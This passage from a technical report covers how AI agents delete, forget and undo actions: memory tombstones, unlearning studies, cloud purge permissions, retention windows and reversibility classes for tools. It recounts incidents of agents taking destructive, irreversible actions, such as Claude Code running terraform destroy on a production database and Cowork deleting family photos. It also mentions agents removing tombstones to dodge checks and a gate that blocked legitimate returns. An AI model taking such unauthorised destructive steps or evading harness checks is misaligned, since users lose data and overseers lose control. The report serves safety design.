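A database tombstone cancels old copies of a deleted item but lets new writes through. If a program writes a new value during the grace period, Cassandra overwrites the tombstone. That makes sense for people, who sometimes want a deleted item back. But an agent can read an old copy or its own notes and write the same content as a new file with today's date, and the tombstone wouldn't stop it. A tombstone for agents would have to recognise the content as well as compare dates.

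The agent's model can also bring back deleted content. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Unlearning*, describe backflow, in which a model regenerates a deleted fact from its trained parameters and the agent saves it to memory again. Their system keeps a permanent blocklist of deleted memory identifiers, in effect a list of tombstones, and excludes those memories from searches. A regenerated fact would presumably get a new identifier and pass the check, so they also train the model to be uncertain about the deleted information. Conversely, *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) found that an agent's memory can restore access to knowledge that researchers had removed from the model.

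In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) built a filter that checks new memories for deleted secrets before saving them. When a user deletes a secret, the system stores a keyed hash, a short code computed from the exact text with a secret key. It computes the same code for each proposed memory and rejects any match. The filter can recognise the secret without storing it, but it misses versions with different capital letters or wording.

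Saleh and colleagues also measured what happens without the filter, using the small model Qwen2.5-7B. Of 76 secrets that the model had already output after deletion, it repeated 64 in a new session when nothing had been written back to memory, and all 76 when the agent had saved them. Two other small models showed little or no such effect. The filter's main limitation is that it can't remove what is already in memory, as the 64 secrets repeated without a write-back show.

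### Deleted facts in an agent's memory

Many agents keep notes between sessions and often store the same fact in several forms. *PLACEMEM* (2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent that stores an outdated refund policy and later receives the corrected one. Replacing the sentence in its memory doesn't update the summaries, links and cached data that the system derived from the old policy. These are like the copy on machine C, except that they may not resemble the original.

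In the main test by Saleh and colleagues, the agent received a secret code, the system wrote a summary of its records, and the researchers then deleted the original record. A single question still recovered the code in 68% of 200 cases, while agents that had never received the code never gave it. Some leakage was inevitable because the summary copied the records word for word. A second experiment is more revealing because the researchers stored the code only as separate parts, along with a rule for combining them. Three models reassembled it in 62% to 99% of cases.

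Recovery fell to zero when the system also removed every summary based on the deleted record and rebuilt those summaries from the remaining records. This requires knowing exactly which records went into each summary, which the benchmark tracked perfectly but a real memory system may not.

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, tested six memory systems on 135 requests to forget something. To pass, a system had to have stored the fact, stop revealing it even under trick questions, keep unrelated facts, and still be able to learn similar new ones. Under this strict standard, where one wrong answer failed the whole request, no system passed more than 1.5% of the requests. On direct questions alone, the best result was 53.6%, from a model that had no separate memory and received the whole conversation.

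Most requests never reached the stored data. The simplest system had no delete function and saved "forget my address" as one more message. With one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, LangMem deleted facts that nobody had asked it to forget, such as a street address. When users replaced a fact, systems using the two stronger models usually gave the new value, but the old value was still in memory and trick questions could bring it out. A better model might interpret requests more accurately, but it can't delete anything unless the memory system gives it a way to.

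Deleted facts also survive in a running session. Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Without Restarting*, deleted a fact from an agent's stored memory while the agent was still working. The agent still revealed the fact in 86% to 100% of cases, exactly as often as with no deletion. Telling the agent to forget the fact reduced leaks in ordinary tasks, but the agent always revealed it in response to at least one of six follow-up questions.

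Yao and colleagues then studied how an agent behaved after a user told it to avoid a certain company and later withdrew that preference. When the researchers removed the original instruction but kept the agent's own notes, the agent still avoided the company in 80% of trials, compared with 32% for agents that had never seen the preference. It never mentioned the preference, so searching its answers for the deleted text would not have revealed the problem.

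The proposed remedy is to replay part of the session. The system records which notes, plans and tool calls followed from each piece of information. To forget something, it returns to the point just before that information arrived and repeats the later steps without it. If the information arrived at step 80 of 100, the system repeats only 21 steps. In the tests, this matched a complete restart while processing about a ninth as much text. During the replay, the system simulates tool calls that would have real consequences, so that it doesn't, for example, send the same email twice.

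Some facts can still be inferred after every copy and summary is deleted. *MemCut* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) placed 456 secrets in long conversations where ordinary messages also hinted at them. For instance, a contract might name a firm, a filing might name its owner, and a dinner booking might name the owner's spouse. After the messages stating the secrets and everything derived from them were deleted, a model given all the related messages could still work out 85% to 99% of the secrets.

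The researchers then had a model choose ten more messages to delete from 20 candidates. This left 39% to 76% of the secrets recoverable, mainly because the search for candidates missed relevant messages. Five well-chosen deletions would have been enough to make any one of the secrets unrecoverable. A tombstone doesn't help here, because the dinner booking isn't a copy of the secret and the user may have good reasons to keep it.

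### Links between facts and search indexes

Several memory systems now track which facts depend on which sources. *Stashbird* (2026) records the conversations that support each fact. When a user deletes a conversation, the system removes only the facts that no other conversation supports. It also withdraws affected summaries from search until it has rewritten them, so that the agent can't find an outdated summary in the meantime.

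Such tracking is not yet standard. According to *Is Agent Memory a Database?* (2026), the memory system Mem0 overwrites or deletes a fact when a newer one contradicts it, which destroys the evidence for the earlier version. Another system, Zep, keeps the old fact and marks when it stopped being valid, but it handles one link at a time, so if a project's deadline changes, it doesn't recheck the meetings planned around it.

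Agents often search their memory through a vector index, which stores each text as a list of numbers representing its meaning. These indexes tend to mark an entry as deleted and leave it in place, because removing it would break links the search relies on. *MERIT* (2026) explains that the leftover links make searches less accurate until a later clean-up, which is similar to Cassandra's compaction.

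The marked entries also keep their content. In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) deleted 500 entries from the vector database ChromaDB and found all 500 intact in its files. They could reconstruct about a quarter of the people's names from deleted biographies. Ordinary searches no longer returned the entries, so an agent checking its own work would conclude that the data was gone. This isn't recoverable deletion, because the database gives the user no way to restore the entries, but the leftover data matters when the law requires an organisation to erase every copy.

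### Restored checkpoints

A checkpoint is also an old copy. If a user asks an agent to forget an address on Tuesday and the harness restores Monday's checkpoint on Wednesday, the address comes back. *Always-On Agents* notes that a restore can also revive a permission the user has withdrawn. The harness could prevent both by storing tombstones outside the checkpoints and applying them after every restore.

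Actions can recur in the same way as deleted data. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) warns that an agent may repeat a payment after a rollback because its restored state has no record of the first one. Ordinary duplicate checks may miss the repeat because agents word their tool calls differently after a restore, according to *ACRFence* (2026). A lasting record of each completed payment, kept outside the checkpoint, would act like a tombstone by showing the restored agent that the payment had already been made.

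### What a tombstone for agents would record

A database tombstone needs little more than an item's identity and a time, but an agent that finds a file missing also needs to know whether someone removed it on purpose. *Always-On Agents* proposes recording, for every stored item, its source, its time, who authorised it and where it may be used. It defines forgetting as placing a tombstone on the item and passing that tombstone on to all summaries, search entries and caches made from the item. Only 66 of the 435 works it surveyed deal with forgetting.

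Applied to the two coding agents, a tombstone for the login module might look like this:

| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Item | The module's path and a hash of its content | Recognises old copies and exact rewrites |
| Deleted by | Coding agent 1, for the project's owner | Shows who can approve a reversal |
| Time | 3 December, 14:10 | Separates old copies from later versions |
| Reason | Replaced by the new sign-in service | Lets another agent see that the deletion was deliberate |
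| Task | "Move all users to the new sign-in" | Links the deletion to other changes made for the same purpose |
| Derived items | Two summaries and one search entry | Lists what to withdraw or rebuild |
| Copies reached | Main project yes, agent 2's copy no | Shows when it is safe to discard the tombstone |
| Saved content | Location of the recoverable copy, if any | Lets a person undo a mistaken deletion |

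The harness would check these records whenever an agent creates a file or saves a memory. If the second agent tried to write the login module again, the harness would give it the reason for the deletion, and the agent could use the new sign-in service or ask the user. The harness shouldn't block the write outright, since the first agent may have been wrong to delete the module. It also shouldn't let either agent remove the tombstone without approval, because an agent could then remove it to avoid the check.

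The reason field needs some caution with personal data, because a reason such as "Deleted because Ana no longer wants her diagnosis on file" would preserve part of what Ana asked the agent to forget. For such items, the tombstone could hold a keyed hash and a general reason such as "user request". The harness would then be less able to recognise the fact when it is reworded, so an agent that had paraphrased it in a summary could still bring it back.

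## Retention windows, storage cost and the right to purge

If a tombstone points to a recoverable copy, someone has to decide how long to keep that copy and who may destroy it early. Cloud services have had to decide both for their customers, and they publish their settings. Most treat "delete" and "purge" as separate operations, so customers can allow an agent to delete data but not to purge it.

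### Delete, undelete and expunge

Google's soft-deletion guideline, AIP-164, is a good model because delete, undelete and expunge are separate calls. Google added expunge to the guideline on 28 April 2026.

Suppose an agent has permission to delete and undelete a company's invoices but not to expunge them. If it notices that it deleted the wrong invoice, it can restore the invoice. If it calls expunge, the service returns a permission error before checking whether the invoice exists. An expunge request can also name only one item, so a caller with permission has to destroy items one at a time.

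The guideline lets each service set its own retention window. Unless a service keeps deleted items indefinitely, it purges them when the window ends. An agent without the expunge permission can therefore still destroy an invoice by deleting it, if nobody notices before then. Withholding the permission only ensures that people have the whole window to notice the deletion.

### Current settings for storage, keys and mail

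Amazon's S3 stores files in containers called buckets. AWS's *Deleting object versions from a versioning-enabled bucket* explains that if the owner has turned on versioning, an ordinary delete request keeps the older versions and puts a "delete marker" on top of them. S3 then responds to requests for the file with a "not found" error. To delete a version permanently, the caller has to give its version ID. S3 sets no retention window, so it keeps old versions until someone deletes them or they expire under a lifecycle rule that the owner has written.

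Restoring a file in S3 closely resembles purging it. According to AWS's *Managing delete markers*, a user undeletes a file by deleting its marker, which requires typing "permanently delete" in the web console. Removing a marker and destroying a version also require the same permission, `s3:DeleteObjectVersion`. AWS's *How can I retrieve an Amazon S3 object that was deleted* warns users to check that they have copied the marker's ID, because they can't retrieve a version they delete by mistake. An agent can avoid this risk by downloading the old version, which requires a different permission, `s3:GetObjectVersion`, and uploading it again.

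Google Cloud Storage turns on soft delete by default for all buckets that support it and keeps deleted and overwritten files for 7 days. Customers can choose any period from 7 to 90 days or turn the feature off, but nobody can purge a file before its retention period ends. If an agent turns soft delete off, the files it has already deleted remain recoverable for that period, but it could permanently delete everything else. Soft delete also can't restore anything from a Google Cloud project after someone deletes the whole project.

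Encryption keys need more care, because losing a key means losing all the data encrypted with it. AWS Key Management Service (KMS) requires the caller to schedule a key's deletion 7 to 30 days ahead (30 by default), and the caller can cancel at any time before then. The key stops working as soon as deletion is scheduled, so a program that still needs it will usually fail while the deletion can still be cancelled. The owner can also set an alarm for any attempt to use the key. Some uses neither fail nor trigger the alarm. For example, people who have downloaded a public key can keep encrypting messages with it, and nobody will be able to read those messages after the deletion.

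Microsoft keeps deleted items in Azure Key Vault, its store for keys and passwords, for 90 days by default. The owner can choose 7 to 90 days when creating the vault but can't change the period afterwards. Purging an item takes a second operation and a separate permission, which Microsoft suggests giving to a different, trusted role. A setting called purge protection blocks early purges. According to Microsoft's *Azure Key Vault recovery management with soft delete and purge protection*, nobody can override it, including administrators and Microsoft. Purge protection is similar to the guaranteed period in the S4 storage server, but it is off by default.

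Gmail separates the right to trash messages from the right to purge them by "scope", the level of access that an app requests from the user. With the `gmail.modify` scope, an agent can read, send and trash messages, but it can't bypass the trash, where messages normally stay recoverable for 30 days. Google allows immediate permanent deletion only under the full-access scope and tells developers not to request that scope for anything else. Muhammad, in a guide for the email software company Nylas, describes a call under that scope that permanently deletes up to 1,000 messages at once.

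### Permissions an agent can do without

The table lists the permission for each step. The Cloud Storage entries come from Google Cloud's *Use soft-deleted objects* and *Set and manage soft delete policies*.

| Service | Delete recoverably | Restore | Purge early | Shorten the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's guideline | Permission to delete | Permission to undelete | Separate expunge permission | Depends on the service |
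| Amazon S3 with versioning | `s3:DeleteObject` | `s3:GetObjectVersion`, to download an old version | `s3:DeleteObjectVersion` | `s3:PutLifecycleConfiguration` |
| Google Cloud Storage | `storage.objects.delete` | `storage.objects.restore`, plus permission to list and create files | Nobody can | `storage.buckets.update`, for later deletions only |
| AWS KMS | `kms:ScheduleKeyDeletion` | `kms:CancelKeyDeletion` | Nobody can | Whoever schedules the deletion, down to 7 days |
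| Azure Key Vault | Permission to delete | Permission to recover | Permission to purge, or nobody under purge protection | Nobody, once the vault exists |
| Gmail | `gmail.modify` | `gmail.modify` | Full-access scope | No scope for this |
| **Should an agent have it?** | Usually | Yes | No | No |

An agent that can't purge old versions in S3 directly could still write a lifecycle rule that expires them, and S3 would then delete them. AWS notes that blocking deletion completely therefore means denying three permissions, including the one for lifecycle rules.

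Keys are the main exception to "usually" in the first column. An agent that schedules a key's deletion makes the data encrypted under that key unreadable, and the loss becomes permanent within about a month unless someone cancels the deletion. AWS recommends disabling a key instead when in doubt. A disabled key also stops working, but there is no deadline for re-enabling it. If an agent must schedule deletions, the owner can limit the waiting periods it may choose with a condition described in AWS's *Control access to key deletion*. Requiring the full 30 days would be sensible.

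None of this helps if the agent works with an administrator's credentials. In AWS, full administrator access includes the right to schedule key deletions. The user therefore has to set up a narrower account for the agent.

### A database deleted along with its snapshots

The command that deleted Alexey Grigorev's database in February 2026 also deleted its snapshots. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries for the DataTalks.Club course platform. Grigorev describes the incident in detail in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, and Fortune reported the same cause.

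Grigorev was using Claude Code and Terraform to move a second website to AWS. Terraform keeps a state file, which lists everything it has built. Claude advised him to keep the new site separate from the course platform, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. The loss then took four steps:

1. The state file was still on Grigorev's old computer, so Terraform assumed that nothing existed and started building duplicates. He noticed the long list of new resources and stopped it.
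2. He asked Claude to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder, including the state file, to the new computer.
3. Claude unpacked that folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the real platform. Grigorev didn't notice.
4. Claude proposed `terraform destroy` as a cleaner way to remove the duplicates. That sounded logical to Grigorev, so he let it run, and Terraform destroyed the platform.

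AWS had taken a snapshot of the database every night, but the snapshots were gone too. Support staff told Grigorev that the request had instructed AWS to delete everything. They then found one snapshot that he couldn't see in his own account, and AWS restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table alone had 1,943,200 rows. To get a quick response, he had upgraded to a support plan that adds about 10% to his AWS bill.

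Grigorev doesn't explain why AWS still had that snapshot. AWS may have kept it for a hidden safety period, as other providers do. Google's *Data Integrity*, a chapter from an older book on running reliable services, uses the term "lazy deletion" for a provider keeping data for up to a few weeks after a customer's program has deleted it. Google Cloud's deletion process also includes a brief internal recovery period. Customers can't rely on such copies, because they can't see them, restore them or check how long they last.

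The snapshots failed as a safeguard because permission to delete the database included permission to delete its snapshots. A separate purge permission would have left the snapshots in place. Grigorev has since made backups that Terraform doesn't manage. Every night, a program restores the latest backup to a new database and runs a query to check that it works. He also turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS, although he points out that a command can still remove it. An agent with broad credentials could run that command, so this is weaker than Azure's purge protection. Claude no longer runs Terraform commands for him.

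### How long the window should be

Let *T* be the time from a mistaken deletion until someone notices it, and *W* the length of the retention window. Recovery fails if *T* is longer than *W*:

```
P(too late) = P(T > W) = 1 − F(W)
```

Here *F(W)* is the share of mistakes that someone notices within *W*. A longer window can only reduce the chance of being too late, but never below the share of mistakes that nobody ever notices.

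Restoring data can also take time. Google warns that a bulk restore in Cloud Storage may take an hour or more to begin, and Atlassian took up to 14 days to restore all the customers affected by its 2022 mass deletion. If the service keeps purging during a restore, *T* must include the restore time.

Public data on *T* is scarce. Google's *Data Integrity* reports that people found most account hijackings and data problems within 60 days, and concludes that there may not be a strong case for keeping deleted data longer. It lists 15, 30, 45 and 60 days as common retention windows. A study of 19 recovery efforts at Google found that the hardest involved small-scale corruption or deletion discovered weeks or months after the faulty software went live.

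An agent that runs every night and deletes a few wrong records each time would cause the same kind of slow loss. But in the incident reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, most users noticed the problem at once. Although the two sources cover very different cases, they suggest that people spot most mistakes immediately and the rest over a long period. Extending a window from an hour to a day may therefore help little, while extending it from a week to a month could help a lot.

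For an illustration, assume that users notice 80% of an agent's mistakes at once. The other 20% take ten days on average, with the same chance of discovery every day. The chance of being too late is then:

```
P(too late) = 0.2 × e^(−W/10)
```

This gives 16% for a window of 2 days, 10% for 7 days and 1% for 30 days. These numbers are invented, and the last one is probably too optimistic because it depends on someone eventually noticing every mistake. A two-day window, such as the 48 hours the hosting company Railway gives its customers, could also run out over a weekend.

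### Photos that were still in the cloud

Claude Cowork's deletion of the Davidov family's photos shows the value of a 30-day window. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441* dates the deletion to 7 February 2026. Davidov says the agent deleted the folder while trying to rename something, according to NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack*. He could not get the photos back with Time Machine, the Mac's backup program, or with ordinary disk recovery. He then called Apple, whose support staff pointed him to a recovery feature in iCloud.

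Both accounts depend on what Davidov posted, but Apple's documentation supports the part about recovery. *Recover deleted files on iCloud.com* explains that users can recover files deleted within the last 30 days, even if the deletion happened on another device, but not files they have permanently removed.

The family was lucky that Davidov found out about the deletion within the retention window, since people may not open old photos for months, and that he reached someone who knew about the feature. A harness could make recovery depend less on luck by listing what the agent deleted and how long each item will remain recoverable. Under Google's guideline, the service already records a `purge_time` on every deleted item, so the harness would only need to show it to the user.

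### What the window costs

At any time, a service with a window of *W* days holds everything that users deleted in the last *W* days. If they delete *r* gigabytes a day, the extra storage settles at:

```
extra storage = r × W
monthly cost = r × W × price per gigabyte per month
```

The amount of live data doesn't affect the cost of retaining deleted data. *Managing Cloud Storage soft delete at scale* (Noer and Roth, 2024) uses an equivalent formula for Google's service. In its example, a customer stores 1,000,000 GB and deletes 100,000 GB a month. At $0.02 per gigabyte per month, the price at the time, a seven-day window costs $459.96 a month, or 2.3% of the storage bill.

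Agents can change this because they often create data and discard it soon afterwards. Noer and Roth point out that Google bills a file deleted after one hour for that hour plus seven days. That comes to 169 hours instead of one.

The next table continues the invented example. A company has 10,000 GB of live data, which costs $200 a month at Noer and Roth's price. Its staff delete 100 GB a day. The company then adds an agent that creates 1,000 GB of test data a day and deletes each file within an hour.

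| Window | Mistakes found too late | Extra storage for staff deletions | Extra storage for the agent's test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 16% | 200 GB, $4 a month | 2,000 GB, $40 a month |
| 7 days | 10% | 700 GB, $14 a month | 7,000 GB, $140 a month |
| 30 days | 1% | 3,000 GB, $60 a month | 30,000 GB, $600 a month |

With a 30-day window, the agent's discarded test data costs three times as much to store as all of the company's live data. Without soft delete, the same test data would cost less than a dollar a month, because only about 42 GB of it exists at any one time.

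On the same figures, extending the window from 7 to 30 days makes about nine more of every 100 mistaken deletions recoverable. For the staff's deletions, this costs an extra $46 a month, so with one mistake a month it is worth it if the average loss exceeds about $515. For the agent's test data, it costs an extra $460 a month, so at the same rate of mistakes the average loss would have to exceed about $5,150, which is hard to imagine for files that the agent can recreate in minutes.

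The obvious solution is to give different data different windows. Google recommends buckets without soft delete for query results, staging files and other temporary files whose accidental loss would do no harm. A person should decide which bucket is temporary, because an agent can misjudge this. Davidov, for example, had allowed Cowork to delete only "temporary" Office files. Even if a person divides the buckets well, an agent might save the only copy of its final results in the temporary one.

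Instaclustr, which runs databases for other companies, turned off Google's soft delete because it cost extra and Instaclustr already keeps its own backups for seven days. Terra, a research platform, warns users that they can't purge soft-deleted files early and will pay for them until the retention window ends. This matters to researchers whose work produces large intermediate files.

Cost-cutting can also remove the protection by accident. Noer and Roth describe a script that finds the buckets where soft delete adds most to the bill and can turn the feature off there. They also give a command that turns it off for every bucket in an organisation, though they recommend the selective approach. An agent asked to reduce a cloud bill could find this advice and follow it without deleting any files, but a later mistaken deletion in those buckets would be permanent.

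### When an agent purges to make room

Deleted data still takes up space, and it can also keep a name reserved or count against a quota. An agent that runs into one of these limits has a reason to purge.

Suppose an agent can't finish a build because the disk is full. It moves 50 GB of old files to the trash, but the trash is on the same disk, so this frees no space and the build fails again. Emptying the trash would free the space, but it would also destroy whatever the user had put there the week before, and the agent couldn't learn that from the error message.

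Names cause a similar problem. If an agent deletes an Azure key vault and tries to create a new one with the same name, the call fails, because Microsoft reserves the name until the retention window ends. Purging the old vault frees the name, but the agent could instead recover the vault or choose another name without destroying anything. Google's guideline has the same restriction and acknowledges that it creates extra work for tools such as Terraform that build systems from a description.

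Quotas can also lead people to delete things. AWS lists reducing the number of keys that count against a quota as one reason to delete keys.

There is little evidence that agents purge data for these reasons. In the forum post *AI Agent deleted all project files in AI Studio after Billing activation*, a user of Google's AI Studio describes getting "Quota Exceeded" errors. During troubleshooting, the agent made an edit that wiped every file in the project, and the built-in version history didn't work. This is a single report with no confirmed cause, and the quota may well have been for model use, in which case deleting files wouldn't have helped. The risk is still plausible because agents look for ways around errors, and purging is often the quickest way.

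Alex B suspects that many projects with soft deletion never set a retention period or schedule a job to remove old rows. An agent asked to shrink such a database would find years of deleted records and have to choose which ones to purge. A scheduled job with a fixed age limit is safer because it can't purge a record that was deleted by mistake yesterday.

The first remedy is to withhold the purge permission from the agent. The agent then stops with an error, which is usually a much smaller problem than a lost archive. The error message should include how much space the deleted data takes up, when the service will free it and who can approve an earlier purge. Without this information, the agent may delete live files to free space.

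A service can also count deleted data against a separate reserve, so that a recoverable deletion still frees space in the agent's own quota. The reserve needs a limit. Once it is full, the service should slow the agent down, as S4 would, or block further deletions until a person has checked, rather than purge the oldest items to make room, as the Windows Recycle Bin does.

For routine clean-up, a harness could let an agent purge files it created in the same session. This would remove most test data and leave the user's older files alone. But the harness would have to check where the content came from, since an agent may have moved the user's text into a new file and deleted the original.

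## Which agent actions can be undone

Trash folders, deleted flags and retention windows apply to deletion, but agents also send e-mails, make payments, publish pages and change access permissions. Deletion is one of the easier actions to undo because the service already holds the content and can keep it, and outsiders rarely notice that an item was gone for an hour. By contrast, the sender loses control of an e-mail as soon as it reaches someone else's inbox.

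Actions other than deletion often fail one of the three conditions that Waghmare and Sufi set for exact restoration: a full record, the authority to write it back, and no outside observers. If an agent removes its user from a shared folder, the user may know exactly what the old permission was, but only the folder's owner can restore it. If an agent publishes a price list on a public website, the action can't be exactly undone once a customer has read the list, even if the agent takes the page down a minute later.

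### Five classes of action

In November 2026, Waghmare and Sufi turned these conditions into five classes, each with a suggested policy for how freely an agent may act:

| Class | Test | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The call changes nothing outside the agent | Reading a file | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | The call meets all three conditions | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then notify the user |
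| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable state at a limited, known cost | Booking a hotel with a fixed cancellation fee | Ask, or stay within a budget approved beforehand |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Removing a colleague's access | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or offset the effect | Sending a confidential file to a client | Never act without explicit authorisation |

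A call gets the class of its worst effect, and a call that the classifier doesn't recognise counts as R4. The class can depend on the call's arguments. For example, a database query that begins with `SELECT` can run functions that change data, so the first word isn't enough to put it in R0.

A harness can move some actions down to R1 by saving the earlier state first. The action keeps its original class unless the harness confirms that the copy exists before the call runs. Recoverable deletion does the same for deletes, at least until the retention window closes. Saving state doesn't work for disclosures or payments, because restoring the user's data doesn't undo what happened elsewhere.

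The classes don't measure how much harm an action does. Sending a customer a thank-you note is R4 but harmless. A medicine delivery cancelled by mistake may be easy to rebook, but the delay could still hurt someone.

### What the tools on offer do

Waghmare and Sufi applied the classes to 536 tools on 20 Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents. They then compared their labels with the protocol's hints and with a reviewer's ratings of 150 of the tools.

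| Class | Tools | Share | Same class from the hints | Same class from the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | 333 | 62.1% | 280 of 303 | 28 of 34 |
| R1 | 31 | 5.8% | 7 of 28 | 1 of 31 |
| R2 | 18 | 3.4% | 0 of 13 | 5 of 16 |
| R3 | 39 | 7.3% | 3 of 39 | 11 of 33 |
| R4 | 115 | 21.5% | 73 of 98 | 30 of 34 |

Most of the tools only read data. Of the 203 that change something, 57% are labeled irreversible and only 15% exactly restorable. These percentages don't reflect how often agents use each tool. Stein estimates that most agent tool use now involves tools that change something.

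The protocol's hints can show whether a tool is read-only, whether it is destructive, and whether it deals with the outside world. To compare these hints with the registry's classes, Waghmare and Sufi counted read-only tools as R0 and any other tools that reach the outside world as R4. They counted the remaining tools as R3 if destructive and R1 if not. The resulting classes differed from the registry's for 118 of the 481 tools with comparable hints, and were stricter for 85 and more lenient for 33.

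Some of this was inevitable, because no combination of hints means "compensable". More worryingly, ten tools classed as irreversible in the registry have hints that amount to read-only. If a harness asked the user before running any tool rated R2 or higher, relying on hints instead of the registry's labels would let 20 tools labelled R2 or higher run without a prompt and add prompts for 41 labelled as safe. Under the protocol, hints are untrusted unless they come from a trusted source, since a malicious server could mark its own tools as harmless.

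But the registry labels are weak evidence too. AI helped draft them, and the only reviewer, Sufi, approved AI-proposed ratings in batches for 139 of the 148 tools that received a rating. Even so, only 75 of the 148 ratings matched the registry, while 67 were stricter and six were more lenient. The 118 differences therefore measure disagreement, not how often the hints are wrong.

The result for R1 matters most, because agents may use those tools without asking first. The reviewer agreed with only one of the 31 labels and moved the other 30 to stricter classes, partly because the reviewer made different assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it. A company should test the restore on its own systems before letting agents use an R1 tool without asking.

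Sorting actions by class also didn't reduce the number of approval prompts. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 harmless runs that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had completed on two public benchmarks. Their gate would have prompted the user 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 times under a rule of prompting before every write. Almost every write in these runs was R2 or higher. Saving a copy before file edits removed only one of those prompts, because only one edit qualified.

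### When a restore erases later work

Restoring an earlier version of a single file can erase later work, just as a ZFS rollback can. If an agent makes a bad edit to a report on Monday and a colleague adds a paragraph on Tuesday, restoring the version from before the edit removes both the edit and the new paragraph.

Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of handling this, using four variants of a text file. The first restores the whole saved file. The cautious alternative restores it only if nobody has touched the file since the agent did. A three-way merge compares the saved original, the agent's version and the current version, and tries to take out only the agent's changes. All four variants gave the same results:

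| Since the agent's edit | Restore the whole file | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has edited the file | Restored | Restored | Restored |
| Someone has edited another paragraph | Later edit lost | File left alone | Agent's edit removed, later edit kept |
| Someone has edited the same line | Later edit lost | File left alone | File left alone |

The same problem occurs in databases. An agent created a table, and someone else added a row to it. When the harness undid the agent's action by dropping the table, the row was lost too. The database was back to its state before the agent started, so a check that compared only those two states would have reported success.

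The command `git reset --soft HEAD~1` undoes the latest Git commit and keeps the files. If the agent committed in the middle of a merge, the command also loses Git's record that a merge was in progress. If a colleague has committed since, it undoes the colleague's commit instead of the agent's. The agent can avoid undoing the wrong commit by checking which one is latest before running the command.

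If the agent has overwritten a database row, the harness can make the restore conditional, writing the old value back only if the row still contains the agent's value. In the tests, this restored the old value when someone had since changed a different row, and kept the newer value when someone had changed the same row.

Whether an action can be undone sometimes depends on software that neither the agent nor the user thinks about. Waghmare and Sufi typed unsaved text into a web form, closed the tab and reopened it. Chromium and Firefox restored text from a plain text box, but Safari didn't. None of the three restored text from a rich-text editor. Closing a tab therefore doesn't fit a single reversibility class, and an agent that tidies up browser tabs could lose a half-written message.

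These were small tests on artificial files, and all the later edits were made before the restore began. They still show that a harness should check for newer changes before it restores anything, and ask the user when the changes overlap.

### Scoring an action before it runs

Fixed classes are coarse, so Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, give each action a score from 0 to 1 instead. A person writes down, for every tool that changes something, how its effect could be reversed. Before the agent's call runs, POLAR looks for a sequence of steps that would undo it and scores each step:

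```
exact inverse exists                      score = w
inverse exists, if a condition holds now  score = w, otherwise 0
only compensation is possible             score = w × (1 − loss)
uses something up, or affects outsiders   score = 0

score of the whole sequence = lowest score of any step
```

Here *w* is the author's confidence in the entry, and *loss* is the part that compensation can't recover, such as a cancellation fee. POLAR blocks any plan that scores below 0.80. In an invented example, a cancellation with a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 0.10 scores 0.855 and goes ahead. If the same plan also notifies an outside company, the score falls to 0 and POLAR blocks it.

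Using the lowest score means one irreversible step is enough to stop a plan. However, the lowest score doesn't reflect how losses add up across steps. Cancelling 50 bookings scores the same as cancelling one, although the fees are 50 times as high.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company. It improved the average task score in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and company. For the airline, the four weaker models gained 0.11 to 0.18 points on a scale from 0 to 1, while the two stronger ones scored lower. For the shop, GPT-OSS-120B fell from 0.455 to 0.213. The calls that POLAR blocked most often for this model were returns and exchanges, which customers can reasonably ask for.

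The score may not have caused the airline gains either. In a separate comparison, Kang and colleagues tested a version that allowed only exact inverses. The airline tools have none, so this version blocked nearly every change, and it gained 0.087 points, about the same as the full system's 0.080. Weak agents may do better on this benchmark when something stops them from acting. Task scores also don't measure prevented harm, and nobody checked which of the 1,745 blocked calls would have been mistakes.

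In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) study what happens when a user changes their mind halfway through a task. They sort actions into four classes and show that how hard it is to adapt depends on what the agent has already done. Suppose the user now wants an outdoor barbecue instead of an indoor dinner. Anything the agent only read needs no reversal, and it can undo a reversible action exactly. If it has sent an e-mail, it needs to send a correction, which no planning method can avoid. If it has made a payment that has settled, it can't fully meet the new request.

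A better model can't reduce the harm from an irreversible action after taking it. It can only delay the action, so an agent should leave irreversible steps until the end of a task where possible.

Zhai and colleagues also propose a rule for how far back an agent should go when a request changes. The agent finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request, returns to the point just before it, compensates for what followed and plans again from there. They tested this with DeepSeek-V3 on simulated event planning, travel and publishing tasks. The rule scored 3.07 out of 5 for quality and discarded 0.78 completed steps per run. Starting over discarded 11.41 steps and scored 3.17, but the difference in quality was too small to be meaningful. Adding the new request without undoing anything scored 2.78. Because the tools were simulated, the tests don't show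 how well real corrections and cancellations work.

The three schemes largely agree, apart from actions that are recoverable only with a lot of help:

| What recovery is possible | Waghmare and Sufi | Kang and colleagues | Zhai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| None needed | R0 | Not scored | Idempotent |
| Exact restoration | R1 | Inverse, sometimes with a condition | Reversible |
| An acceptable result at a known cost | R2 | Compensation, with a reduced score | Compensable |
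| Recovery through other people or open-ended effort | R3 | No separate class | Irreversible if the cost is prohibitive |
| No recovery | R4 | Score of 0 | Irreversible |

### The nearest substitute for each action

An agent often doesn't need to perform the irreversible version of an action. The next table classifies eight common actions from R0 to R4, though the class depends on the service.

| Action | Class if done directly | Nearest substitute | What the substitute can't fix |
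|---|---|---|---|
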